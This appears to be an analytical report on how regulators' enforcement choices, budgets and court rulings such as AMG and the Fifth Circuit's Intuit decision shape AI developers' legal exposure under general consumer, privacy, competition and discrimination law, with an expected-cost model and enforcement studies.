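# How regulators' enforcement priorities decide whether general law constrains AI developers

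## The general laws that apply to AI companies and the bodies that enforce them

Most of the law that binds artificial intelligence (AI) companies is older than their products. It includes rules against misleading customers, misusing personal data, fixing prices, discriminating and selling dangerous goods. Legislatures wrote these rules with other businesses in mind, and they cover AI companies because they cover nearly everybody. Some places have added AI-specific statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act. The general laws apply with or without such statutes, but they have consequences for a company only when a regulator, a state's lawyers or an injured person enforces them. This report therefore tests the claim that a developer's legal exposure depends less on the wording of these laws than on which cases agencies choose, how many staff they have and whether they can prove a case about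 a model.

Legal exposure here means the cost a company can expect from a law, given the chance of a case, the likely sanction and the chance that the sanction stands. It differs from the public's exposure to harm. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a million people puts the public at risk, but its maker's legal exposure stays near zero if nobody brings a case. A company that overstates its product's accuracy in an advertisement may do little damage and still spend years in litigation. Legal exposure also depends on whether the company is the developer, which builds the model or product, or the deployer, which uses it in its own business, as an employer does when it screens job applicants with a vendor's software. Discrimination law, for example, applies first to the deployer.

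### Five bodies of law

Consumer protection is the broadest of the five. The main US provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, along with much of competition law. An overview of the agency's powers (FTC, 2025) sets out the tests for unfairness and deception. A practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. A firm that advertises its chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer, without having compared the two, risks a deception case.

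An unfair practice is one that does consumers substantial harm, or probably will, when they cannot reasonably avoid that harm and the benefits to them or to competition do not outweigh it. Suppose a company releases a voice-cloning tool with no safeguards and scammers use it to imitate people's relatives. The victims never bought the tool and could hardly have avoided the injury, so the dispute would be over whether the tool's benefits to everyone else outweigh the harm. Congress excluded banks and common carriers from the FTC's general authority. State attorneys general enforce similar state statutes, and in June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into possible harm to users (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

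Data protection law governs what companies may do with information about identifiable people. Under the leading example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, must keep the data accurate and must answer requests to see, correct or erase it. A developer that trains a language model on billions of web pages collects names, photographs and medical histories, and the model may generate a false criminal record for a real person. Each European country has an independent data protection authority that can investigate and fine companies. In cross-border cases, the "one-stop-shop" rule gives the lead to the authority where the company has its main EU establishment, which for many American technology firms is Ireland. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the FTC uses Section 5, and more than 20 states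 have privacy laws of their own.

Competition law forbids agreements that restrain trade, abuse of a dominant position and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The FTC and the Department of Justice enforce it at the federal level in the United States, and the European Commission and national authorities enforce it in Europe. For example, the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, alleging among other things that the software reduced competition between landlords. In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (2025), Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera cite a Biden administration estimate that algorithmic rent pricing cost renters about $3.8 billion in 2023. They add that such suits are difficult because price-fixing law usually requires proof of an agreement, and landlords who follow the same algorithm may never have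 spoken to one another.

Anti-discrimination law covers two wrongs. Intentional discrimination means treating people worse because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice has unequal and unjustified effects on a protected group, regardless of intent. Disparate impact matters a good deal for AI because a hiring model trained on the records of a mostly male workforce may rank women lower even though no one designed it to. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both wrongs in employment, and an employer can defend a screening tool with unequal results by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the main federal enforcer in employment. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division covers housing, lending and education, among other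 fields, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers credit.

Product safety law lets regulators act against dangerous goods, often through a recall. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates vehicles and the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates most household goods. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce product safety law. Driving software that fails to brake for a stopped fire engine fits easily under these laws because the software is part of a car, but a chatbot fits much less well.

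### From complaint to appeal

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents and written answers. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) notes that FTC investigations are generally non-public before a charge, and that outsiders learned of this one from The Washington Post. The investigation shows how much has to go right for an agency before a law has any effect on a company beyond legal fees.

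A case usually begins with a complaint or tip from a customer, competitor, employee or newspaper, and without one there may be no case. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, but the department in charge received only two complaints in two years. State auditors then reviewed 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026).

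When a complaint arrives, staff make a preliminary inquiry. They read the company's advertisements and terms of service and may ask it questions, which it can decline to answer. They can drop the matter at this point, and the public usually never hears about it.

The next step is a compulsory demand. The FTC's demand to OpenAI covered model training and risk assessment. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* reports that it also sought, among other things, every advertisement or public statement about the accuracy of OpenAI's products, every disclosure of their limitations, and any research into how consumers understood them. These requests closely match the elements of deception. The advertisements would show what the company represented, and the research would help show whether a reasonable consumer was likely to be misled. Hamilton's (2023) *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed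 by FTC* described the inquiry as one into scraping public data and publishing false information. A company that objects to a demand can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. If the company loses and still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. An investigation can end at this stage because the documents prove nothing, because a court sides with the company, or because staff move to other work.

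The FTC's commissioners need "reason to believe" that someone has violated the law before they can bring a charge, and they can decline to bring one however strong the staff's evidence is. If they go ahead, the company may settle through a consent order, which sets binding terms that the company accepts without admitting liability. The FTC takes public comments on the order for thirty days before deciding whether to make it final. If the company doesn't settle, the case goes to trial in federal court or before an administrative law judge inside the agency, who may recommend dismissal. Either side can appeal that judge's decision to the commissioners, who issued the complaint.

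Even when the FTC wins a case, it may collect no money. An administrative win usually results in an order to stop the conduct. The FTC has also made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. A first violation of Section 5's general ban normally carries no civil penalty (a fine paid to the state). The FTC can seek penalties when a company breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule, or knowingly does what the agency has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. To obtain refunds after an administrative order, the FTC must wait until all appeals are over, then show a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

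The company can challenge the order in a federal court of appeals, and the losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If a court sets the order aside, the agency has spent years on the case and has no order to enforce. Most European data protection authorities can sanction a company in fewer steps because they can impose fines themselves, but the company can challenge those fines in court too.

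### Law in books and law in action

Legal scholars describe the gap between a rule and how it is applied as the difference between "law in books" and "law in action". The terms come from the title of a 1910 article by the American jurist Roscoe Pound, later dean of Harvard Law School. In a passage that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes, Pound distinguished "the rules that purport to govern the relations of man and man" from those that actually do. He opened the article with Tom Sawyer, who has read that prisoners always dig their way out with a knife. When Tom gets blisters, he switches to a pickaxe but keeps calling it a knife. Pound thought lawyers constantly do the same, departing from a rule in practice while claiming to follow it.

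His sharpest example is police interrogation. According to the textbooks, the law protected suspects from interrogation before trial, yet American officers routinely questioned them very harshly, sometimes violently. He observed that officers never did this to a rich man suspected of breaking the antitrust laws, who was covered by the same rule but had a lawyer and could get before a judge.

Pound named three causes of the gap: legal thinking cut off from the social sciences, overly rigid legislation, and slow and expensive machinery for administering the law. The third comes closest to agency staff and budgets, but he gave it only a few sentences. In *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, his French translator, Decoux, notes that Pound used "action" to mean chiefly what courts do, and that people now cite the article more for its title than for its contents. Applying "law in action"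 to a regulator's choice of cases therefore stretches Pound's meaning, though the police example already extends it in that direction.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports the same gap between legal form and practical force in Japan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates. Because it relied on documents, it could establish which bodies exist and what mandates they hold, but not whether they have the specialists or the budget to carry them out. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats partial enforcement as normal because agencies run by people have limited capacity and so detect and punish only some violations.

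### The argument that existing law is enough

On April 25, 2023, the heads of four US enforcement bodies (the CFPB, the Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC) declared that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems as they do to any other practice (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, 2023, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*). Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in the agency's press release: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The joint statement traced unlawful discrimination to skewed data, models too opaque for even their developers to check, and developers who misjudge where customers will use their tools. The CFPB had already told lenders that they must explain why they refused someone credit, however complex the model.

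The agencies pledged in their statement to use their powers vigorously, but a note at the end says that it creates no new rights or obligations and is not enforceable. The statement also did not bind their successors. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC has since announced it will no longer bring such claims.

Groups with different aims welcomed the premise. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had been urging agencies to use their existing powers against algorithmic harm, noted the statement in *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023). Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, agreed that the agencies needed no new civil rights laws for AI, but she worried that they would pursue biased software harder than biased people. Supporters of rolling back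 AI regulation have since gone further, arguing that if existing law covers the worst risks, legislatures have little reason to write more.

Brennen and colleagues tested the argument that existing law suffices in housing, employment, lending, insurance and the information environment. They found that coverage is wide but has gaps. For example, most states let insurers use data that stand in for a protected characteristic, and no federal or state law requires insurers to test their models for accuracy. Their more general objection is that broad consumer statutes apply only after harm has occurred and do not require companies to audit anything beforehand. The argument therefore depends heavily on enforcement, because such a law will restrain a developer only if the developer expects someone to enforce it.

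### What might set a developer's exposure

Legal exposure may depend mostly on the statute's wording. If so, it should change when legislatures amend that wording and differ between jurisdictions whose statutes differ. Two state laws that took effect on the same day in January 2026 offer some support for this. An employer breaks the Illinois law if its AI has a discriminatory effect, while the Texas law requires intent. The same hiring tool with the same results can therefore be unlawful in Illinois and lawful under Texas's AI statute, regardless of what any agency decides to do.

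Courts and private plaintiffs may matter more than regulators. Derek Mobley applied for over 100 jobs through systems run by the software company Workday, was repeatedly rejected, and sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. No agency had to decide to bring the case. If suits like it are common and succeed, developers will gain little when a regulator loses interest. But *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that private plaintiffs, unlike agencies, must show a concrete injury of their own, which is hard when an AI system does a little harm to a great many people.

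Enforcement choices may decide whether general law constrains AI developers. Sharma and Rozenshtein give reasons to expect this, including that Congress controls agencies' budgets, technology firms outbid agencies for experts, and a new administration can reverse agencies' priorities. On this account, two developers under identical statutes can face very different legal exposure, and a developer's exposure can rise or fall sharply when an agency gets a new chair or loses its technologists, without any new legislation.

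## How enforcement turns a legal rule into an expected cost

Economists calculate the expected cost of breaking a law by multiplying the probability of punishment by its size. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as a choice like any other. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. The model covers tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, so it extends easily to a company deciding whether to license its training data or take it without a license. How often someone offends depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all term that includes income from lawful work and willingness to break the law.

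In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, which dates from 1970, Stigler (1974) multiplied the fine by the chance of conviction to get what he called a first approximation of the expected punishment. For example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction gives an expected punishment of $100.

For a company facing a regulator, the probability is itself a product, because a sanction costs money only after several other things have happened:

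Expected cost = P(detection) × P(case opened) × P(adverse decision) × P(survival on appeal) × P(collection) × size of the sanction

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For instance, the chance of an adverse decision is the chance among cases the agency has opened.

### An invented example

Suppose a European authority can fine a developer up to €400 million but typically fines about 5% of that, or €20 million. It notices and opens a case over one violation in five. One in ten of those cases ends in a fine, seven in ten fines survive appeal, and the state collects nine in ten of the fines that survive. These numbers are fictional, but real European authorities also fine only a small share of the companies they look into, and some large fines remain unpaid.

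€20,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = €252,000

A developer that faces a maximum penalty of €400 million therefore has an expected cost of about €250,000, or 0.06% of that maximum. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| No change | €252,000 |
| The legislature doubles the maximum fine | €504,000 |
| The authority opens a case over 80% of violations | €1,008,000 |
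| The authority sets fines at 20% of the maximum | €1,008,000 |
| The authority opens no cases | €0 |

In this example, opening more cases raises the expected cost more than doubling the maximum fine does only because it quadruples the chance of a case. Quadrupling the maximum would also give €1,008,000, since the formula gives priorities no more weight than statutes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gap between two developers' expected costs, measured in logarithms, is the sum of the gaps in each factor. Enforcement priorities therefore explain most of the variation in exposure only if the chance of a case varies more, between companies or over time, than fines and court results do.

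There is some reason to think that enforcement priorities decide whether a general law constrains AI developers. Legislatures rarely quadruple a maximum fine, and the GDPR's maximum is the same in every member state. An agency's leaders, however, can end a routine type of case with one memo, as the FTC's did with disparate impact, and if any factor in the expected cost is zero, the whole cost is zero. But legislatures can also set a factor to zero, as Congress did when it kept banks out of the FTC's general authority. Enforcement can also raise the expected cost only so far, because a probability can't exceed one. An authority that already opens cases over half of all violations can at most double that factor, while a legislature can raise a fine as far as the courts allow.

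The wording of a law affects both the size of the fine and what the agency has to prove. The burden of proof in turn changes the chance of an adverse decision and the chance that the decision survives appeal. The factors also influence one another, which the multiplication ignores. An authority that opens four times as many cases will probably take on weaker ones, and a smaller share of them will end in fines. A developer facing a fine of €800 million will spend more on lawyers to contest it than one facing €400 million. Both increases in the table are therefore probably too large.

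In Becker's analysis, a 10% increase in either the chance of conviction or the severity of punishment has the same effect on someone indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to a heavier punishment, and someone who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. People with experience of the courts commonly held that certainty deters more than severity, and state data on seven felonies mostly supported this view. Becker inferred that criminals on balance like risk. A company with lenders, insurers and a cautious general counsel may instead dislike it. If so, a rare but ruinous fine will deter the company more than the fine's expected value suggests, which is a point in favor of the statute's maximum penalty.

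Becker's model also implies that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more, since fines cost little to impose and investigators are expensive. This quickly becomes impractical. In the example, the overall chance of a paid fine is 1.26%. Stigler's rule for a deterrent penalty is to add the harm and the enforcement costs, then divide by the probability of punishment. Even ignoring enforcement costs, a violation that does €20 million of harm would require a fine of nearly €1.6 billion, four times the legal maximum. Stigler also warned against punishing small offenses almost as severely as large ones, because a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

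Stigler's most useful observation for the question of AI developers is that it is much easier to adjust a policy a little every year through the committee that sets an agency's budget than to amend the statute. If the public comes to mind an offense less, it can leave the law alone and fund less enforcement. Stigler thought this flexibility desirable, but he was less happy with how agencies spent their money. They had no measure of the right amount of enforcement and often pursued many easy cases to make their record look better. In fiscal 1966, for example, the FTC inspected 12,625 plants for the labeling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases at a cost of about $1.3 million. These figures measure the agency's activity but not how much harm it prevented. Stigler's account is a reason to expect enforcement to vary more than statutes do. He offered no data on how often budgets change policy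 in this way, so testing that expectation requires the records of actual agencies.

### What the FTC can collect when it wins

In April 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of getting money from a company that breaks Section 5 for the first time. The FTC had sued Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans that the agency considered deceptive, under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. The trial court also ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion, but the justices unanimously reversed that order.

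The official summary in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) gives the justices' reasons. An injunction governs future conduct, while restitution makes up for past conduct. Congress also enacted a separate refund provision with conditions, Section 19, two years after Section 13(b). It would hardly have added those conditions if the agency could already get the same money without them.

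Section 13(b) had been the FTC's main way to obtain money for first violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency told a Senate committee that for forty years the provision had produced the overwhelming majority of refunds in its fraud cases. The agency agreed with the Supreme Court's reading of the statute and asked Congress to change the law.

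The remaining option is Section 19, which lets the FTC go straight to federal court for refunds if a company has broken one of its consumer protection rules. If the company has breached only Section 5's general ban, the agency must first obtain an administrative order and then go to federal court. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) describes this second route as slow and demanding on staff. Section 19 also requires the agency to put a dollar figure on what consumers lost, which it can't always do. In the inspector general's example, the FTC settled with the operator of a pornography site that had failed to block thousands of images of child sexual abuse and of adults who had not consented. The agency could not quantify a monetary loss, so the victims received no money through the settlement. Many complaints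 about chatbots would raise the same difficulty. A subscriber lost at least the price of the subscription, but someone who got dangerous medical advice from a free chatbot paid nothing, and the harm is hard to express as a refund.

Two later rulings have made the administrative route even less attractive. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, wanted to argue that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional without first going through the FTC's own proceedings. The question, according to Willamette Law Online's *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC* (2023), was whether Congress had meant such arguments to go through the agency's review process. All nine justices sided with Axon and held that federal district courts can hear them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Companies can therefore bring these challenges in federal court while the administrative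 case is still going on, though the decision did not strike down anything the FTC does. The FTC Office of Inspector General counts the decision as a further source of delay in cases where the agency wants refunds.

The ruling in Intuit's case goes further. The FTC had ordered Intuit to stop advertising its TurboTax software as "free", since many people could not use it without paying. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the order in March. The court relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not try fraud claims before its own judges. According to Kelley Drye's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FTC’s Cease-and-Desist Order Against Intuit* (2026), the court reasoned that deceptive advertising claims come from the common law of fraud and deceit, so a federal court has to hear them. Three months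 later the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision.

To get refunds through the longer route under Section 19, the FTC must first obtain an administrative order. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit holds FTC adjudication of deceptive advertising claims is unconstitutional* (2026) concludes that the court has essentially dismantled that step for deceptive advertising. The FTC can still sue in federal court under Section 13(b), but since *AMG* it can get only an injunction there, not refunds.

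The ruling does not cover unfairness claims and binds only the Fifth Circuit, but the FTC Act lets a company appeal an order in any circuit where it does business. Intuit, which has its headquarters in California, appealed in the Fifth Circuit, and a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions nationwide could do the same.

The last factor in the formula can therefore be close to zero even when every other factor is high. A developer that exaggerates its model's accuracy and loses its first Section 5 case may only have to change its advertising and pay its lawyers. This result comes from the provisions Congress wrote and how the courts interpreted them, not from the priorities of the FTC's leaders, so it counts against the idea that priorities matter more than the text of the law.

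### Why the FTC looks for a rule

When the company has broken a specific rule or statute, however, the FTC can seek refunds directly, and often civil penalties too. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation. Each affected customer may count as a violation, so the total can grow quickly. For a breach of a rule, the agency must show that the company knew, or should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct.

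Existing orders have a similar effect. In 2012 Facebook accepted a consent order over its privacy practices and paid nothing. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order. A developer that signs a consent order today may regard it as cheap, but it exposes itself to a much larger penalty if it later breaks the order.

The agency has adapted to these differences. The FTC Office of Inspector General reports that after *AMG* the agency turned to cases in which it could allege a rule violation and so go directly to court for refunds. Telemarketing, for example, is covered by detailed rules. The FTC told the Senate that it had brought 175 actions over unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million in penalties and consumer relief. Its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies took effect in April 2024, and by February 2026 the agency had used it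 in 11 cases. Stigler complained of agencies that picked easy cases, but the FTC now has a legitimate reason to pick cases with a rule behind them, since those are the ones in which victims get their money back.

An AI developer may have more money at stake in its checkout page and age checks than in anything its model outputs. No FTC rule deals specifically with chatbots that invent facts. But a federal statute on online subscriptions covers companies that sign customers up without clear consent or make it hard to cancel, and it carries penalties from the first violation. Amazon paid $2.5 billion in 2025 to settle a case under that statute about its Prime membership. Another statute and its rule cover data collected online from children under 13.

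Settlement is one of two ways the FTC can get around its lack of monetary powers. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over claims that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". A company may prefer paying a modest sum to fighting for years, even if the agency would have struggled to win that sum in court.

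The other way is to sue jointly with a state whose own law provides for refunds and penalties. The FTC did this with Maryland's attorney general against Lindsay, a group of car dealerships. The settlement makes more than $75 million in charges potentially eligible for refunds, and the state will administer both the refunds and a civil penalty. *AMG* reduced what the FTC can obtain by itself, but a developer's expected cost for a first violation is still above zero because states can join the suit.

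### Orders to destroy a model

Some FTC orders require a company to delete technology it has developed instead of paying a penalty. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it had turned on face recognition by default for most users after saying it would wait for their consent, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. A consent order that became final in 2021 imposed no penalty but required Everalbum to delete former users' photos, the face data it had extracted without consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed using its customers' photos.

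The following year the government settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or obtaining their consent. Because that conduct breaks the children's privacy rule, the government could seek a penalty, and the companies paid $1.5 million. They also had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

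Lawyers call this remedy model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement. Its cost to a company isn't tied to any statutory maximum. A developer usually can't separate out what a trained model has learned from particular records, so if it built the model partly with unlawful data, complying may mean training a new one from scratch. It then loses what it spent on training, as well as sales until the replacement is ready. If a model cost €200 million to train, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it is an expected cost of €200,000, before any lost revenue. That is not far below the €252,000 expected fine in the invented example. The order also removes the advantage the company gained from the data, whereas a fine may let it keep both the model and the customers.

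This threat may be weaker against the largest developers. Everalbum and WW agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete a model. Such a company could cite *AMG* and argue that an injunction may only govern future conduct, while deleting an existing model punishes past conduct. The FTC could answer that continuing to sell the model continues the violation. A judge might also hesitate to order the deletion of a general-purpose model with millions of users if only a small fraction of its training data was unlawful.

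Delay also weakens deletion as a remedy. By the end of a case lasting several years, the developer may have retired the model, and the dispute would be about whether its successors derive from it. In the expected-cost calculation, deletion is a very large loss with a very uncertain probability, and a risk-averse developer will give it more weight than multiplying the loss by its probability would suggest.

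### Whether enforcement changes what firms do

Becker's evidence came from felonies, so it doesn't show whether companies respond to inspections and fines. Workplace safety offers one of the cleanest tests of that, because California's safety agency has chosen some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 workplaces the agency had picked with 409 similar ones it could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a margin of error from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. Because the selection was random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors choosing employers who were about to improve anyway. The study doesn't establish that fear of punishment caused the improvement, since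 inspectors may also prevent accidents simply by pointing out hazards such as an unguarded saw.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed water pollution violations at American pulp and paper mills in different states. One additional fine cut the violation rate in that state by about two-thirds over the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills saw the fine and concluded that the regulator was serious. Sanctions that involved no money had no detectable effect. Because the fines were not random, the study is weaker evidence of causation than the Californian one, and two-thirds is a surprisingly large figure. But if it is even roughly right, the FTC's difficulty in getting money for first violations matters for compliance well beyond the company that committed the violation.

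*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. From a sample of 960 industrial plants, the researchers randomly selected a group to be inspected twice as often, and the regulator assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Officials had poor information about pollution, but they concentrated their own visits on the plants they expected to be the dirtiest, and so found more extreme polluters than the extra visits did. Using a model of the regulator's behavior, the researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one.

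This result supports the view that the choice of cases has a large effect, independently of their number. It also shows why it is risky to change one factor in the formula and assume the others stay constant.

How well these findings apply to AI is uncertain. Safety inspectors can see a missing guard rail, and pollution inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney. But no consumer or data protection agency routinely visits AI developers, and a chatbot's bad answer may leave no trace outside the company's own logs. The studies also cover industries with hundreds of similar plants, where a manager who sees a neighbor fined can infer that his own plant could be fined for the same thing. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so they may learn a great deal about an agency's intentions from one case, or they may learn only about the peculiarities of one rival.

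### Costs outside the formula

Investigations are expensive even when no charges follow. In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers have to read such requests, engineers find the records, and managers prepare for questions, all before the agency has charged anyone. Becker noted that his model could include the costs of arrests and trials that end without a conviction. Stigler complained that agencies don't count the costs they impose on the people they pursue, and thought the public should in principle reimburse those who win their cases.

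Suppose that answering an investigation costs the developer in the invented example €3 million. A one-in-five chance of a case then adds €600,000, more than twice the expected fine, and brings the total expected cost to €852,000. Doubling the maximum fine now raises that total by only about 30%, to €1,104,000, while raising the chance of a case from 0.2 to 0.8 still quadruples it, to €3,408,000. Investigation costs strengthen the argument that priorities matter because they depend on whether the agency opens a case and hardly at all on the statutory maximum. These sums are still small for a company worth hundreds of billions, but a start-up might not survive them.

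Damage to reputation can cost a firm much more than the fine. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured how share prices changed when British financial regulators announced penalties against listed firms. On average, the firms lost about nine times as much in market value as they had to pay. But this happened only when the misconduct had hurt the firm's own customers or investors, not when it had hurt outsiders.

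A chatbot company that deceives its subscribers has reason to fear publicity. The maker of a voice-cloning tool has less reason to fear it when scammers use the tool to defraud strangers by phone, because the paying customers are content with the product. When the harm falls on outsiders, the company's exposure depends much more on the formal sanction.

The formula also requires probabilities that nobody has. A burglar may know roughly how often police catch burglars in his town, but a developer launching a new kind of product has few or no earlier cases to judge from. Becker did not assume that offenders had perfect knowledge, and companies seem to rely on limited information. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 American firms about severe environmental penalties against others in their industry. Only 42% could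 identify the prominent case the researchers had in mind, though 89% remembered some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said they had taken some action on their own compliance after hearing of such cases.

A regulator can therefore affect many companies with one well-publicized case, at least while they remember it. Companies may also fail to notice when the odds of a case change, and so stay careful after the odds have fallen or careless after they have risen.

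The same survey is a reason not to take the expected-cost calculation too literally. Thornton and her colleagues concluded that most of the firms were already complying for other reasons, and that news of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their own routines and reassured them that compliance was not foolish. Some companies obey a rule because they think it is legitimate, or because their lawyers treat legal duties as binding whatever the odds of a penalty. A developer like this changes its conduct when the legislature changes the wording of the law, regardless of who runs the agency. But even its compliance may depend partly on enforcement, because the expense is harder to defend to shareholders when competitors break the same rule year after year without being punished.

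## How free agencies are to choose their cases

An agency's priorities can change a developer's legal exposure only if the law lets the agency choose not to pursue some violations. Enforcement discretion is the freedom to decide which suspected violations to investigate, charge, settle or drop. US federal agencies have broad discretion, European data protection authorities have less, and the European Commission is in between when it enforces competition law.

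### The American presumption

The American rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for warnings on the drugs' labels, seizure of the prisons' supplies and prosecutions along the supply chain. The agency had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff would probably fail to cause a quick and painless death. The FDA refused. It doubted that it had jurisdiction, and said it could decline anyway because it generally acted against unapproved uses only in cases of serious danger to public health or blatant fraud.

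An appeals court found the refusal irrational, partly because the FDA did regulate drugs for euthanizing animals. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Federal law generally lets people challenge an agency's failure to act, except when the decision is "committed to agency discretion by law". Eight of the justices held that a refusal to enforce presumptively falls within that exception, so courts generally can't review it.

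The justices' reasons were largely practical. Before it acts, an agency has to assess whether someone broke the law, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere. It is better placed than a judge to weigh these questions. The justices added that an agency that does nothing is generally not coercing anyone, and much of a court's job is to protect people from coercion. They also compared an agency's refusal to act to a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive.

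Courts can correct too much enforcement far more easily than too little. A developer that the FTC sues can argue in court that the agency has gone too far, but a customer who thinks the FTC should have sued usually can't get a court to review that decision.

Congress can take this discretion away. A statute on union elections, for example, says that the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue if an investigation finds probable cause, and in 1975 the Supreme Court let a union member challenge a refusal to sue. Section 5 leaves the choice to the FTC's commissioners, because it requires a complaint only if they have reason to believe that someone has broken the law and also think that a case would be in the public interest.

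The justices also left open whether courts could review an agency's refusal to act if the agency refused solely because it believed it had no jurisdiction, or if it had adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its statutory duties. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, thought courts might also review cases where an agency refused to enforce a regulation still in force, violated someone's constitutional rights or took a bribe. In *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, Sunstein (1985) offered a range of grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce.

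For AI, the exception for extreme policies matters most, because a new agency head is more likely to end a whole type of case than to intervene in a single one. The FTC's decision to stop bringing disparate impact claims is a general policy of this kind, but the agency still brings many other cases under Section 5, so a court would probably not find that it had abandoned the statute. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, an appeals court rejected a claim of abdication in a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action. The court also found nothing in the statute or the agency's own regulations to measure the refusal against.

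Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but thought the presumption was incompatible with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals while deferring heavily to any agency that honestly decided how to spend limited resources. The FDA easily passed that test, since the drugs' use in executions affected only about 200 people at the time and nobody had offered evidence that the FDA's stated reasons were false. Under Marshall's approach, someone who suspected that the FTC had dropped a case against a developer as a political favor could have tried to prove it in court.

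### The European duty to answer complaints

Under the GDPR, anyone who thinks a company is misusing their personal data can complain to a data protection authority. The authority must handle every complaint with due diligence, investigate it as far as is appropriate and report the outcome within a reasonable time. A complainant who is unhappy with the decision can take the authority to court, which reviews the decision in full.

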